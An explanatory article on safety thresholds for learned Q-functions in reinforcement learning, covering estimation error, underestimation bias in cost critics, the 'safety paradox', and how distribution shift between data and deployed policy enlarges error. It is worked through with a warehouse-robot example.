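# Safety thresholds on learned Q-functions: bounding the estimation error and tightening the threshold so that the guarantee holds

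## What is a safety threshold on a Q-function, and what does it promise?

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a score for what happens, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The same mathematics can predict harm. A safety Q-function estimates how much harm to expect from a proposed action in a given situation. A safety threshold is the highest estimate at which the machine is allowed to take the action. This way, nobody has to write out a list of forbidden moves. But a computer has to learn the Q-function from data, so its estimates can be wrong, and an estimate that is too low can let the machine take a dangerous action.

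### States, actions and the Q-function

Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods from a loading dock to a packing station. Its state, s, is everything relevant about the present moment: its position, speed and load, and the locations of nearby people and forklifts. Every half second it takes an action, a, which is a speed and steering command. Each action leads to a next state, s′, which depends partly on chance. A policy, π, is the rule for choosing actions. In the standard definition, also used in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

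A delivery lasts at most 400 steps and ends early if the robot hits something. The safety requirement is that the probability of a collision during a delivery is at most d = 0.05. A real robot would need a lower limit, but 0.05 keeps the arithmetic simple.

To turn harm into a number, designers attach a cost c(s,a) to each step. They often discount later costs as well: a cost t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its size, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. This gives near-term harm more weight and keeps the total finite when a task has no end. The Q-function is the expected total:

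Q(s,a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting in s, taking a, then following π.

The E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. The last clause matters because the same action in the same state has a different Q if a riskier policy takes over afterwards.

Neighbouring steps obey a relation that goes by the name of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)],

where a′ is the action that π picks in s′. Harm from here on equals harm in this step plus discounted harm from the next step on. Learning algorithms lean on this because it spares them the wait for the end of the run. After each recorded step, the algorithm compares its current estimate for (s,a) with the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and moves the former towards the latter. The result is the estimated Q-function, Q̂.

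A safety check has to look ahead because forbidding only the steps that are themselves unsafe can come too late. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. A check on the present step alone would pass the car because it has not hit anything yet, even though it can no longer brake in time.

### Three quantities under one name

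Researchers use "safety Q-function" to mean at least three things. The most general is the expected discounted cost above, which suits harms that add up, such as wear or spillage. Its threshold has the same unit as the cost.

For the robot the natural quantity is the probability of failure. Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use the recursion

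Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′,a′)].

Suppose the robot comes to a blind corner. At full speed it has a 4% chance of hitting something in the next step and, if it gets around the corner, a 2% chance of a collision later in the delivery. With γ = 1, Q = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.059. This is over the limit, even though the immediate risk alone is under it. If slowing down cuts the immediate chance to 0.5%, Q falls to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02 ≈ 0.025 and the action passes.

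Srinivasan and colleagues include a discount γ to limit how far back a failure signal travels, but when γ is below 1, the learned value is no longer strictly a probability. At γ = 0.99, a collision certain to happen 300 steps from now contributes 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is below a limit of 0.05. The robot example therefore keeps γ = 1, which works because every delivery ends.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats the probability of failure as an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for failing. This is correct if failure ends the run and there is no discount. If the robot can scrape a shelf and drive on, the expected cost is the expected number of scrapes. Wachi and colleagues give the general relation: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. For example, a robot that scrapes shelves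 ten times in 1% of its deliveries, and never in the rest, has an expected count of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. A cap on the expected count therefore also caps the probability of failure, but it can be much stricter than necessary.

The remaining quantity, the safety margin value, comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Its basic form contains no probabilities. Let h(s) be the clearance to the nearest obstacle, negative once the robot has hit it. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, gives the value of a state as

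V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)},

and the version for a state and an action is Q(s,a) = min{h(s), max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}. This is the smallest clearance along the whole future path, provided that the robot steers as well as it possibly can from the next step on. The car beside the kerb has a clearance of one metre and a negative value. Where the surroundings can interfere, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also assume the worst possible disturbance after each action.

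For learning purposes the undiscounted recursion has a defect: repeated updates need not settle on a single answer. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted form that does settle:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The solution approaches the true margin as γ approaches 1, but differs from it for any smaller γ because a large clearance now can outweigh a collision later. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, point out that the discounted function therefore fails their definition of a safety filter, which requires that any sequence of actions that pass the filter keep the system out of failure forever.

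From here on, a higher Q means more danger. An action passes if Q ≤ d, and more caution means a lower threshold. For the safety margin value, higher is safer, so an action passes if its value is at or above the threshold, and more caution means a higher threshold. The sign convention varies across work on reachability. Li and colleagues make h positive in failure, as do Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, so min and max swap places and higher means danger again. Ganai and colleagues also note that replacing h with a 0-or-1 failure marker and averaging over chance makes the recursion yield the probability of failure, so the margin and the probability are more closely related than their formulas suggest.

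### Filtering actions and constraining policies

A safety filter applies the threshold d to each action the policy proposes. It allows the action if Q(s,a) ≤ d and otherwise hands control to a fallback policy, such as braking to a stop. If Q is a failure probability, and the robot takes an action with Q(s,a) ≤ 0.05 and then follows the policy that Q describes, the probability of a collision in the rest of the delivery is at most 0.05. But the filter changes the policy when it replaces actions, so Q has to describe the robot's behavior with the filter on.

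With a safety margin value, the threshold instead promises that a passing action leaves at least one safe continuation open. Later actions must still follow such a continuation, which is why the filter of Sue and colleagues replaces a rejected action with the one that has the best safety value.

A threshold can also apply to a whole policy. The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. Most solvers subtract a penalty from the expected reward, equal to λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds d, and raise λ while the policy is over the limit.

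Here the cost is an average over starting states, so a policy can meet the limit overall while exceeding it from some of them. If half the robot's deliveries start at a dock where its collision risk is 0.09 and half at one where it is 0.01, the policy meets a limit of 0.05 exactly. An action filter with the same threshold would reject the opening moves at the first dock. Ganai and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of the policy-level approach, because a limit that allows some violations cannot enforce safety in every state.

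Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a filter does not address how to find the best policy within the limit. Rao and colleagues add that if the task policy does not account for safety, it keeps moving toward the boundary and the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the motion jittery. Neither objection concerns the safety guarantee itself, and the action filter is the method that depends most on Q being accurate in each individual state.

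### The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues

In *Learning to be Safe*, for example, the machine first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no damage, and learns a "safety critic", a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of failure. It then uses the critic while learning the real task. At each step it samples several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated failure probability exceeds the threshold, and picks among the rest in proportion to how likely its policy was to choose them. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The training objective also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions.

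Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on runs in which the filter was already active, because the critic's estimates depend on the policy that produced its training data. Early in training the agent behaves almost at random, so a critic trained on unfiltered runs would overestimate the danger of even a careful action, since poor actions tended to follow it.

In a simulated navigation task with two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. It fell into a pit about 1% of the time while learning the real task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, and the same robot without a critic fell roughly three times as often. In a third task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the method dropped the cube least often, but the unfiltered learner performed the task better.

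These improvements are real, but they do not show that the threshold bounds the risk. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy stays within its threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic equals the true failure probability for every state and action it has experienced, that the practice data cover whatever the machine encounters later, and that a safe action always exists. They state that they make these assumptions for the analysis and not for the experiments, where they tuned the threshold during the practice phase like any other setting. Sue and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their filter loses its guarantee when the learned values are imperfect, and they compensate by adjusting the threshold until the system behaves acceptably. This can work well, but it does not establish how much adjustment is enough.

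### What a confidence interval asserts

To answer that, we need a bound on how far Q̂ can be from Q. Suppose the engineers choose one state and one action in advance, the blind corner and a moderate speed. They put the robot there 1,000 times, start it with that action, let its policy finish the delivery, and count 30 collisions, so Q̂ is 0.03. Another thousand trials would give a slightly different count, so the true Q might be higher. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.04 at 95% confidence. The gap between the estimate and this limit, here 0.01, is the confidence radius, ε. Then Q ≤ Q̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = 0.05 is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The bound is one-sided because only an estimate that is too low is dangerous.

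The 95% describes the procedure. If the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh trials, at least 95% of the limits they computed would lie at or above the true Q. Q is a fixed number, so the 95% is not the probability that this particular Q is below 0.04. Assigning a probability to that would require a prior belief about Q and a different calculation.

In the 5% of data sets for which the interval fails, the true risk could also, in principle, be anything. The interval assumes that the trials resemble the situation in which the robot will work, so a thousand runs in an empty hall are weak evidence about its risk in a hall full of forklifts. Both d and δ happen to be 0.05 here, but d limits how often the robot crashes, while δ limits how often the interval misses the true risk.

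The interval's main limitation for a filter is that it covers only one state and one action. If engineers compute 200 such limits, each at 95%, as many as ten may be wrong on average, and the filter may well pick the actions whose estimates came out too low. The filter needs a uniform bound, a single ε that holds for all states and actions at once. Engineers can't run a thousand trials for every state and action, so they have to derive ε from the same limited data as Q̂.

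### Lowering the threshold by the error

Given such an ε, the central idea takes one line:

If Q ≤ Q̂ + ε, then allowing only actions with Q̂ ≤ d − ε keeps Q ≤ d.

The tightened threshold is d − ε. With ε = 0.01, the robot may take only actions whose estimated collision probability is at most 0.04. The moderate approach to the corner, at 0.03, is still allowed. An action estimated at 0.045 is not, even though it is under the original limit of 0.05, because its true risk could be as high as 0.055. Mestres and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole policy. They derive a high-probability bound on how far their training method can exceed its constraint, and note that tightening the constraint by that amount keeps the policy within the original limit with high probability.

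The algebra is trivial, and the only difficulty is finding a small enough bound ε on the estimation error. If the smallest bound the data support is ε = 0.06, the tightened threshold is negative. No estimated probability can meet a negative threshold, so the robot never leaves the dock.

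## Why does a learned Q-function make dangerous actions look safe?

How small ε can be depends on the kind of errors in Q̂. For a safety Q-function, the harmful error is optimism, an estimate below the true Q. Much of the error from learning raises the estimate about as often as it lowers it. But when an agent uses these estimates to choose actions, it tends to pick the ones whose risk is underestimated.

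### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause is a shortage of data. Suppose the warehouse robot tries an action ten times, and the true risk of collision on each try is 0.06. Over many such batches, the observed collision rate averages 0.06, so the estimate is unbiased. But 54% of the batches (0.94¹⁰) contain no collisions and give an estimate of zero. When failures are rare, an estimate from so few tries is therefore too low more often than not.

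Q̂ also has a mathematical form, usually a neural network, that may not fit the true Q. A function that cannot bend sharply will smooth over narrow hazards. If the risk is 0.20 in a ten-centimetre strip beside a pillar and 0.01 in the rest of that metre, a function with a single value for the whole metre will estimate about 0.03. This is slightly too high in most places and far too low in the strip, where the danger is greatest. A more flexible function only partly solves the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a handful of points. A sixth-degree polynomial missed some of the points, while a ninth-degree one could fit them all but was less accurate between them. Such errors can make the estimated risk too high or too low.

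The Bellman update bootstraps, meaning it learns from its own estimates, so an error in Q̂ at the next state affects the estimate at the current one. Bootstrapping mostly passes on existing errors, whether too high or too low. But if the estimates start near zero, it tends to keep them too low early in training, because each round of updates propagates a cost back by only one step. If a collision happens thirty steps after a bad turn, it takes about thirty rounds to raise the estimate for the turn.

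The worst errors occur for actions that are not in the data. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on a fixed set of recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative scores while its Q-function predicted very large positive ones, and adding more recordings did not close the gap. They attribute the gap to learning targets that used the Q-function's values for actions the expert never took. No recorded outcome could correct those values, and bootstrapping spread their errors to states that the data did cover.

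Extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate risk, but with safety data it often underestimates it. If the robot's logs come from a careful operator who never took the blind corner at full speed, they contain hardly any collisions. A network fitted to them will probably predict low risk at full speed too.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Now suppose that Q̂ is right on average for every action in some state, and let a* be the action that is truly safest. In any one data set the lowest estimate is at most Q̂(a*), because a* is among the candidates. Averaging over data sets gives

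E[min over a of Q̂(a)] ≤ E[Q̂(a*)] = Q(a*) = min over a of Q(a).

So the lowest estimate is too low on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. It is correct on average only if no other action's estimate ever falls below that of a*.

The effect can be large. Suppose the robot has ten possible commands at the blind corner, each with a true collision risk of 0.06. The limit is 0.05, so the filter should reject all ten. If the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, each action passes when its error is below −0.01, which has a probability of 0.31. The filter rejects all ten with probability 0.6915¹⁰, or about 0.025, so at least one forbidden action passes 97.5% of the time. The lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest risk estimate averages 0.06 − 1.54 × 0.02, or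 about 0.029, which is about half the true risk.

With two actions, the chance of a wrong pass would be 52%. With a hundred actions, the lowest estimate would average about 0.01. The filter therefore needs a uniform bound rather than a separate confidence radius for each action.

The ten errors are unlikely to be independent, since a single network produces all ten estimates and will make similar errors at similar speeds. If the errors were identical, the chance of a wrong pass would drop to 31%, but a wrong pass would then include all ten actions.

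Having one safe option does not remove the problem. Suppose one of the ten commands is braking, with a risk of 0.01. Braking will now usually have the lowest estimate, and that estimate will be roughly right. But the filter admits every action under the threshold, and the task policy then picks among them by reward. There is still a 96% chance that at least one of the nine dangerous actions passes the filter, and a policy rewarded for speed will choose it over braking.

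### From overestimated reward to underestimated cost

Researchers first worked this out for rewards, where the agent takes the action with the highest estimate and the bias is upward. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that with n equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −w and w, each update overestimates by γw(n−1)/(n+1) on average. If the robot's errors were spread evenly with the same standard deviation of 0.02, w would be about 0.035. At γ = 1, the lowest of the ten estimates would then average about 0.032, close to the figure for normal errors.

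Thrun and Schwartz also found that the bias is greatest when all actions are equally good and disappears when the error ranges of the two best actions do not overlap. They expected it to be large in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good positions. In their experiments on a simulated robot, one type of network often learned values at least 10 too high, although the largest possible reward was 1.

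In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt connected the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overvalued the item. He proposed learning two estimates from separate data, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. For the robot, the second estimate of the chosen action would average 0.06, which is correct. This removes the bias, but each estimate is noisier because it uses only half the data. Its standard deviation grows to about 0.028, so the second estimate of the chosen action would still fall below the limit of 0.05 about 36% of the time.

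In a later paper, van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the effect does not require independent errors. If the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the best-looking estimate is too optimistic by at least √(C/(m−1)). For the robot, this minimum is 0.02/3, or about 0.007, and it occurs when nine estimates are 0.007 too low and the tenth is 0.06 too high. It is much smaller than the typical effect, and no action would pass because the lowest estimate would be 0.053. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found large overestimates in Atari games, where the environment adds no noise.

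The work of Kumar and colleagues on fixed data sets completed the explanation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, maximisation selects optimistic errors, bootstrapping propagates them, and offline learning adds actions from outside the data.

For costs the signs flip, so the concern is underestimation. The Bellman equation for Q contains no minimum, because the next action comes from the policy π, but training still selects for low estimates. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm pushes it towards actions with a low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Bootstrapping then copies these errors into the estimates for earlier states.

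Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two established methods for training under a cost limit. They compared the estimated costs during training with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the simulated environments. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 test episodes to check a method that also reuses data from earlier policies. It severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still attribute constraint violations in such methods to biased cost estimates and to exploration that ignores cost.

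Errors also matter more in a cost estimate than in a reward estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an algorithm has to compare a cost estimate with a fixed number. If Q̂ is 0.02 too low for every action, the ranking is perfect, but the filter passes actions with a true risk of 0.07. In policy training, a small error around the limit can make the algorithm relax the penalty on cost when the policy is over the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same distinction between rewards and costs for learning from fixed data. The methods in both papers address this problem by training with deliberately pessimistic cost estimates.

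### The safety paradox

Successful training can also make the safety Q-function less accurate, because a policy that seldom fails produces few examples of failure to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. As violations become rarer, the estimate of the feasible region (the set of states from which the policy never violates the constraint) gets worse, and a policy trained on that estimate can become less safe again. By contrast, an agent that earns rewards more often also collects more examples of earning them.

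Their analysis concerns the quantity F(s) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the discounted failure probability that the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues estimates, taken for a state rather than for a state and an action. Suppose engineers run the policy K times from s and average the results. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected relative error is at most

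|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N. A safer policy takes longer to fail, so μ rises and γ^μ shrinks. Under some further assumptions σ² rises too, so both terms grow.

They illustrate this with a random walk that starts at 0, steps right with probability p and otherwise left, and fails when it reaches a point L. Take L = 10. At p = 0.9 the walk fails after 12.5 steps on average, so about 8% of its samples are violations, and N has a standard deviation of 2.7 steps. At p = 0.6 it lasts 50 steps on average, only 2% of the samples are violations, and the standard deviation is 35 steps. (The paper has the variance growing with L². N is a sum of L independent stages, so its variance grows with L, but the direction of the result is the same.)

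With γ = 0.97 and K = 100, the bound rises from about 2% to about 520%. A direct calculation for the same walk gives an actual error rising from about 0.6% to about 5%, so the effect is real in this example, but the bound greatly exaggerates it. The bound's second term does not contain K, so the bound stays above zero however many runs the engineers make, while the actual error shrinks to zero.

The theorem also requires N to have a finite mean and variance, so the policy must eventually fail from every state from which it can fail at all. Most of the warehouse robot's deliveries end without a collision, so the theorem does not apply to it. The proof covers averages over complete runs, and the argument that extends it to bootstrapped estimates is less formal.

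A bigger obstacle to applying this result to a safety threshold is that its bound is on relative error, whereas the threshold depends on absolute error. A thousand trials of an action with a 5% failure rate give a standard error of 0.007, or 14% of the true value. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the standard error is about 0.001, as large as the true value, so the relative error is higher even though the absolute error is lower. A filter with a limit of 0.05 would allow the second action whether its estimated failure rate was 0.001 or 0.002.

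The filter is more likely to be harmed by variation in K, the number of runs from each state, which the theorem holds fixed. Once the robot stops taking corners at speed, it collects no more data about fast cornering, where Q is high and the filter's accuracy matters most. The network keeps changing as it fits new data from quiet corridors, so its estimate for fast corners can drift with no new data to correct it.

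### A second policy that causes violations

Yang and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to collect more violations. In their method, feasible dual policy iteration, the ordinary "primal" policy pursues the task within the estimated feasible region and reduces the estimated danger outside it, while a "dual" policy learns to violate the constraint. Whenever more than 95% of recent state-action pairs look feasible, the dual policy collects half of the new samples. The total number of samples stays the same, so the method doesn't benefit from extra data.

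The dual policy is riskier than the primal policy, so using its samples unchanged would distort the estimate of the primal policy's risk. The algorithm therefore reweights each sample by how much more or less likely the primal policy was than the dual policy to take the same actions up to that point. These weights become useless if the two policies differ too much, so a constraint also keeps the policies close.

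They tested the method in 14 simulated environments, including small vehicles avoiding hazards and running robots under a speed limit. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all environments. Adding it raised that share about tenfold in most environments. They also plotted the error of the safety estimate over 100,000 states in four of the environments. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and spread much more widely without it. This error result is better evidence for the paradox than the theorem is, because it concerns the absolute error of a bootstrapped network.

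In a task where a small vehicle drives to a goal among hazards, the number of violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the return fell from 26.5 to 25.8. In a box-pushing task, violating steps fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but this drop is within the variation between the five training runs, and a simpler penalty method reached 0.38. The dual policy had the lowest average cost over all 14 environments, but it did not have the lowest cost in every environment or eliminate violations.

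More violations are not always better. When the dual policy took over at 50% instead of 95%, the average cost over eight environments, measured relative to an ordinary learner without safety constraints, rose from 0.003 to 0.020. Letting the two policies diverge further raised it to 0.060. Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute the first result to distributional mismatch. They attribute the second to excessive divergence between the policies.

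Yang and colleagues accept the objection that a robot should not crash on purpose. They say they designed the method for training in a simulator, where violations do no damage and only the final policy is used in the real world. For a robot that learns while it works, they point to methods that allow violations only inside a model of the environment. In both cases, the robot learns from crashes in the simulator or the model. If simulated forklifts brake faster than real ones, the extra violations will give a precise estimate of the risk from the simulated forklifts, not the real ones.

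A less demanding approach is to reuse past violations. Gao and colleagues store unsafe states in a memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. In their tests, this brought the bias of the cost estimate close to zero. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well, and adding 5 even led to more violations than adding 3. But the memory holds states that recent policies visited, so a policy that has stopped failing adds nothing to it. For driving, where Gao and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to sample unsafe states, they suggest filling the memory from existing records. Those records come from other drivers, so engineers would have to reweight them to learn much about the new policy's risk.

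## How much does a mismatch between the data and the deployed policy enlarge the error?

Engineers usually train Q̂ on data from a different policy than the one they deploy. How much this mismatch matters depends on how single-step errors add up along the robot's path, and on how much more often the robot visits badly estimated states than those states appear in the data.

### From one-step residuals to the error in Q

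Nobody can compare Q̂ with the true Q, because Q is unknown. Training can only compare Q̂ with itself one step later, and the gap is the Bellman residual. If optimism counts as positive, the residual is

B(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ E[Q̂(s′,a′)] − Q̂(s,a).

The true Q has no residual, so Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]. Subtracting Q̂(s,a) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γ E[Q̂(s′,a′)] on the right, gives

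Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) = B(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′) − Q̂(s′,a′)].

The error now is the residual now plus the discounted error at the next step. The same equation applies to the error at the next step, and to the one after that. Repeating the substitution gives

Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) = E[B₀ + γB₁ + γ²B₂ + …],

where Bₜ is the residual at step t when the robot starts with (s,a) and then follows π. The leftover term after t substitutions carries a factor γᵗ and vanishes. The error in Q̂ is therefore a Q-function in its own right, with residuals in place of costs.

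The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). Dividing them by this sum turns them into a probability distribution over the state-action pairs the policy visits, with early visits counting most. If p_π stands for this visit distribution, then

Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) × (average of B over p_π).

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory of learning from fixed data sets, gives the same identity averaged over starting states. The identity is exact, and positive and negative residuals cancel in it.

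If the residual is never larger than 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which is twice the robot's threshold of 0.05. A uniform error can reach this bound. If Q̂ is 0.1 too low everywhere, the estimate at the next step is too low by the same amount, so the residual is only 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.001. The robot's own Q has γ = 1, so the bound is the residual multiplied by the number of steps left in the delivery. With 400 steps left and a residual of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.4.

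The exact identity gives a much smaller error than the worst-case formula when large residuals are rare. Suppose γ is again 0.99 and the residual is 0.02 in the strip beside the pillar and zero elsewhere. If 1% of the policy's visits fall in the strip, the error is 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. The worst-case formula would allow an error of 2, which is uninformative because an estimated probability can't be off by more than 1. With the same residuals, a policy that stays close to the pillar and makes 5% of its visits in the strip would have an error of 0.1.

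### From the policy's visits to the data

Training makes the residual small on average over the data, and the identity needs its average over p_π. The density ratio connects the two. Let p_D be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and suppose that p_π/p_D never exceeds C. For any function g,

average of g² over p_π = average of (p_π/p_D) g² over p_D ≤ C × (average of g² over p_D).

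Taking square roots shows that the root-mean-square size of g under the deployed policy is at most √C times its size on the data. If C = 25, an error of 0.01 on the data can grow to as much as 0.05 under the deployed policy.

The bound is tight when all the error is where the ratio is highest. Suppose the strip makes up 0.1% of the data and 2.5% of the robot's visits, a ratio of 25. If the residual is 0.316 in the strip and zero elsewhere, its root mean square is 0.01 over the data and 0.05 over the visits.

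Combined with the identity, this gives

|average error in Q̂ over starting states| ≤ √C/(1−γ) × (root-mean-square residual on the data).

At C = 25 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 500. With a residual of 0.01, the bound allows an error of up to 5, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a residual below 0.00002.

Jiang and Xie also bound the residual itself, under conditions on the function class that come up below. Up to a constant factor, the error is then at most

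V/(1−γ) × √(C ln(|F|/δ)/n),

where V is the largest possible value of Q, |F| is the number of candidate functions and n is the number of recorded steps. With V = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and the values above, an error of 0.01 takes about 42 billion steps, before the omitted constant. Nobody would set a robot's threshold from this formula. Its use is to show the scaling: the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C and to 1/(1−γ)².

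Some of the excess comes from squaring the residuals. In the strip example, the root-mean-square residual over the robot's visits is 0.05, but the identity uses the plain average, which is only 0.008. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that replaces the maximum ratio with the average ratio over the policy's visits. In the example, this lowers the ratio from 25 to about 1.6 and the bound on the average residual from 0.05 to about 0.013.

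C compares visits to state-action pairs rather than whole runs, and the difference can be large. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from a policy that picks at random and the new policy always picks the same action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the random one, so C = 2. Over 400 steps, however, it produces its sequence of actions 2⁴⁰⁰ times as often. This is why reweighting complete runs, as Yang and colleagues do, works only for policies that stay close to each other.

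### Which policies the data have to cover

Theorists call C the concentrability coefficient. It can be moderate for a single policy, but many classical guarantees require one C that holds for every policy the algorithm might consider. This is because the algorithm's choice of policy depends on the data, so nobody knows it in advance.

Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) object in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that this assumption is strong and hard to verify. In medical records, decisions with a poor prognosis may be rare or absent for many conditions, so some policy has a huge ratio even if the records cover the good policies well. The coefficient can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the robot faces 20 two-way forks in a row and every route ends in a different place, there are about a million routes. No data set can give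 every route more than a millionth of its runs, so C is at least a million for the worst policy.

The milder condition, partial coverage, requires a moderate C for one good policy. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this condition because real data come from reasonably good policies and so should contain few records of, for example, cars driving off cliffs. The condition is reasonable for finding a good policy but suits a safety filter less well, because the filter must evaluate any action the task policy proposes, including ones that a careful operator never took.

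Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues derive the bound C rather than assuming it. Their algorithm estimates how often each pair occurs in the data and ignores future rewards from pairs that occur less often than a chosen frequency b. If no policy visits any pair more often than U, the ratio on the remaining pairs is at most C = U/b. For example, with U = 1% and b = 0.04%, C is 25. Raising b lowers C but excludes more actions, and the guarantee then holds only relative to policies that rarely visit excluded pairs. The guarantee also requires accurate estimates of the frequencies.

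They count states and actions together because an action can be common in a state that is itself rare in the data. Some methods, including the one Kumar and colleagues developed, check only whether an action was common in its state. Suppose a route takes 50 actions in a row, and the operator chose each one 90% of the time. Every action looks well supported, but only about 0.5% of the runs followed the route to its end. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues simulated a task of this kind, with one long sequence to get right, and found that these methods often failed because they relied on estimates for states that the data hardly contained.

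### Covering features instead of states

A density ratio does not account for similarities between states or between actions. If the records contain speeds of 0.5 and 1 m/s and the robot now drives at 1.5 m/s, the ratio is infinite. But if the Q-function has a simple form, what is learned at one speed applies to another, and the data only have to cover the features the function uses.

Suppose the residual is a straight-line function of speed, and half the data are at 0.5 m/s and half at 1 m/s. The residual at 1.5 m/s is then twice the residual at 1 m/s, minus the residual at 0.5 m/s. If the root-mean-square residual on the data is 0.01, the residual at 1.5 m/s is at most 0.032, which is √10 times as large. The squared residual therefore grows by a factor of at most 10, and this coefficient replaces the infinite C.

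For functions that are linear in a list of features φ(s,a), the general formula is

C_feature = max over u of (uᵀΣ_π u)/(uᵀΣ_D u),

where Σ_π and Σ_D are the averages of φφᵀ over the policy's visits and over the data. A direction u is a combination of features, and the data need some variation in every direction that the policy uses. Jiang and Xie also describe a weaker requirement, which is enough if only the average residual matters:

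C_mean = φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄, where φ̄ is the average feature vector over the policy's visits.

Suppose the robot instead spends half its visits standing still and half at 1.5 m/s, with the same data as before. C_feature is then 9, but C_mean is only 1 because the average speed, 0.75 m/s, is the same as in the data.

Both coefficients depend on the assumption that risk changes linearly with speed. If the robot can stop within the distance it sees around the corner at 1.2 m/s but not at 1.3 m/s, the risk jumps between those speeds, and data from slow runs won't show the jump. An infinite density ratio at least shows the engineers that they have no records at 1.5 m/s.

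### Why an average bound does not protect a single state

In the same example, C_mean is 1 but the filter is still dangerous. A residual of −0.01 at 0.5 m/s and +0.01 at 1 m/s extends to −0.03 at a standstill and +0.03 at 1.5 m/s. The residual averages zero over the robot's visits, so the estimate of its overall risk is correct. But the filter compares each action's Q-value with the threshold, and the positive residual makes fast driving look safer than it is, so the filter can allow driving that is too fast.

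Squaring the residuals prevents this cancellation but still allows large errors in rare states. If the root-mean-square error over the robot's visits is 0.01, a state-action pair with 1% of the visits can have an error of 0.1. A pair with one visit in 10,000 can have an error of 1, which means the estimate can be 0 where a crash is certain.

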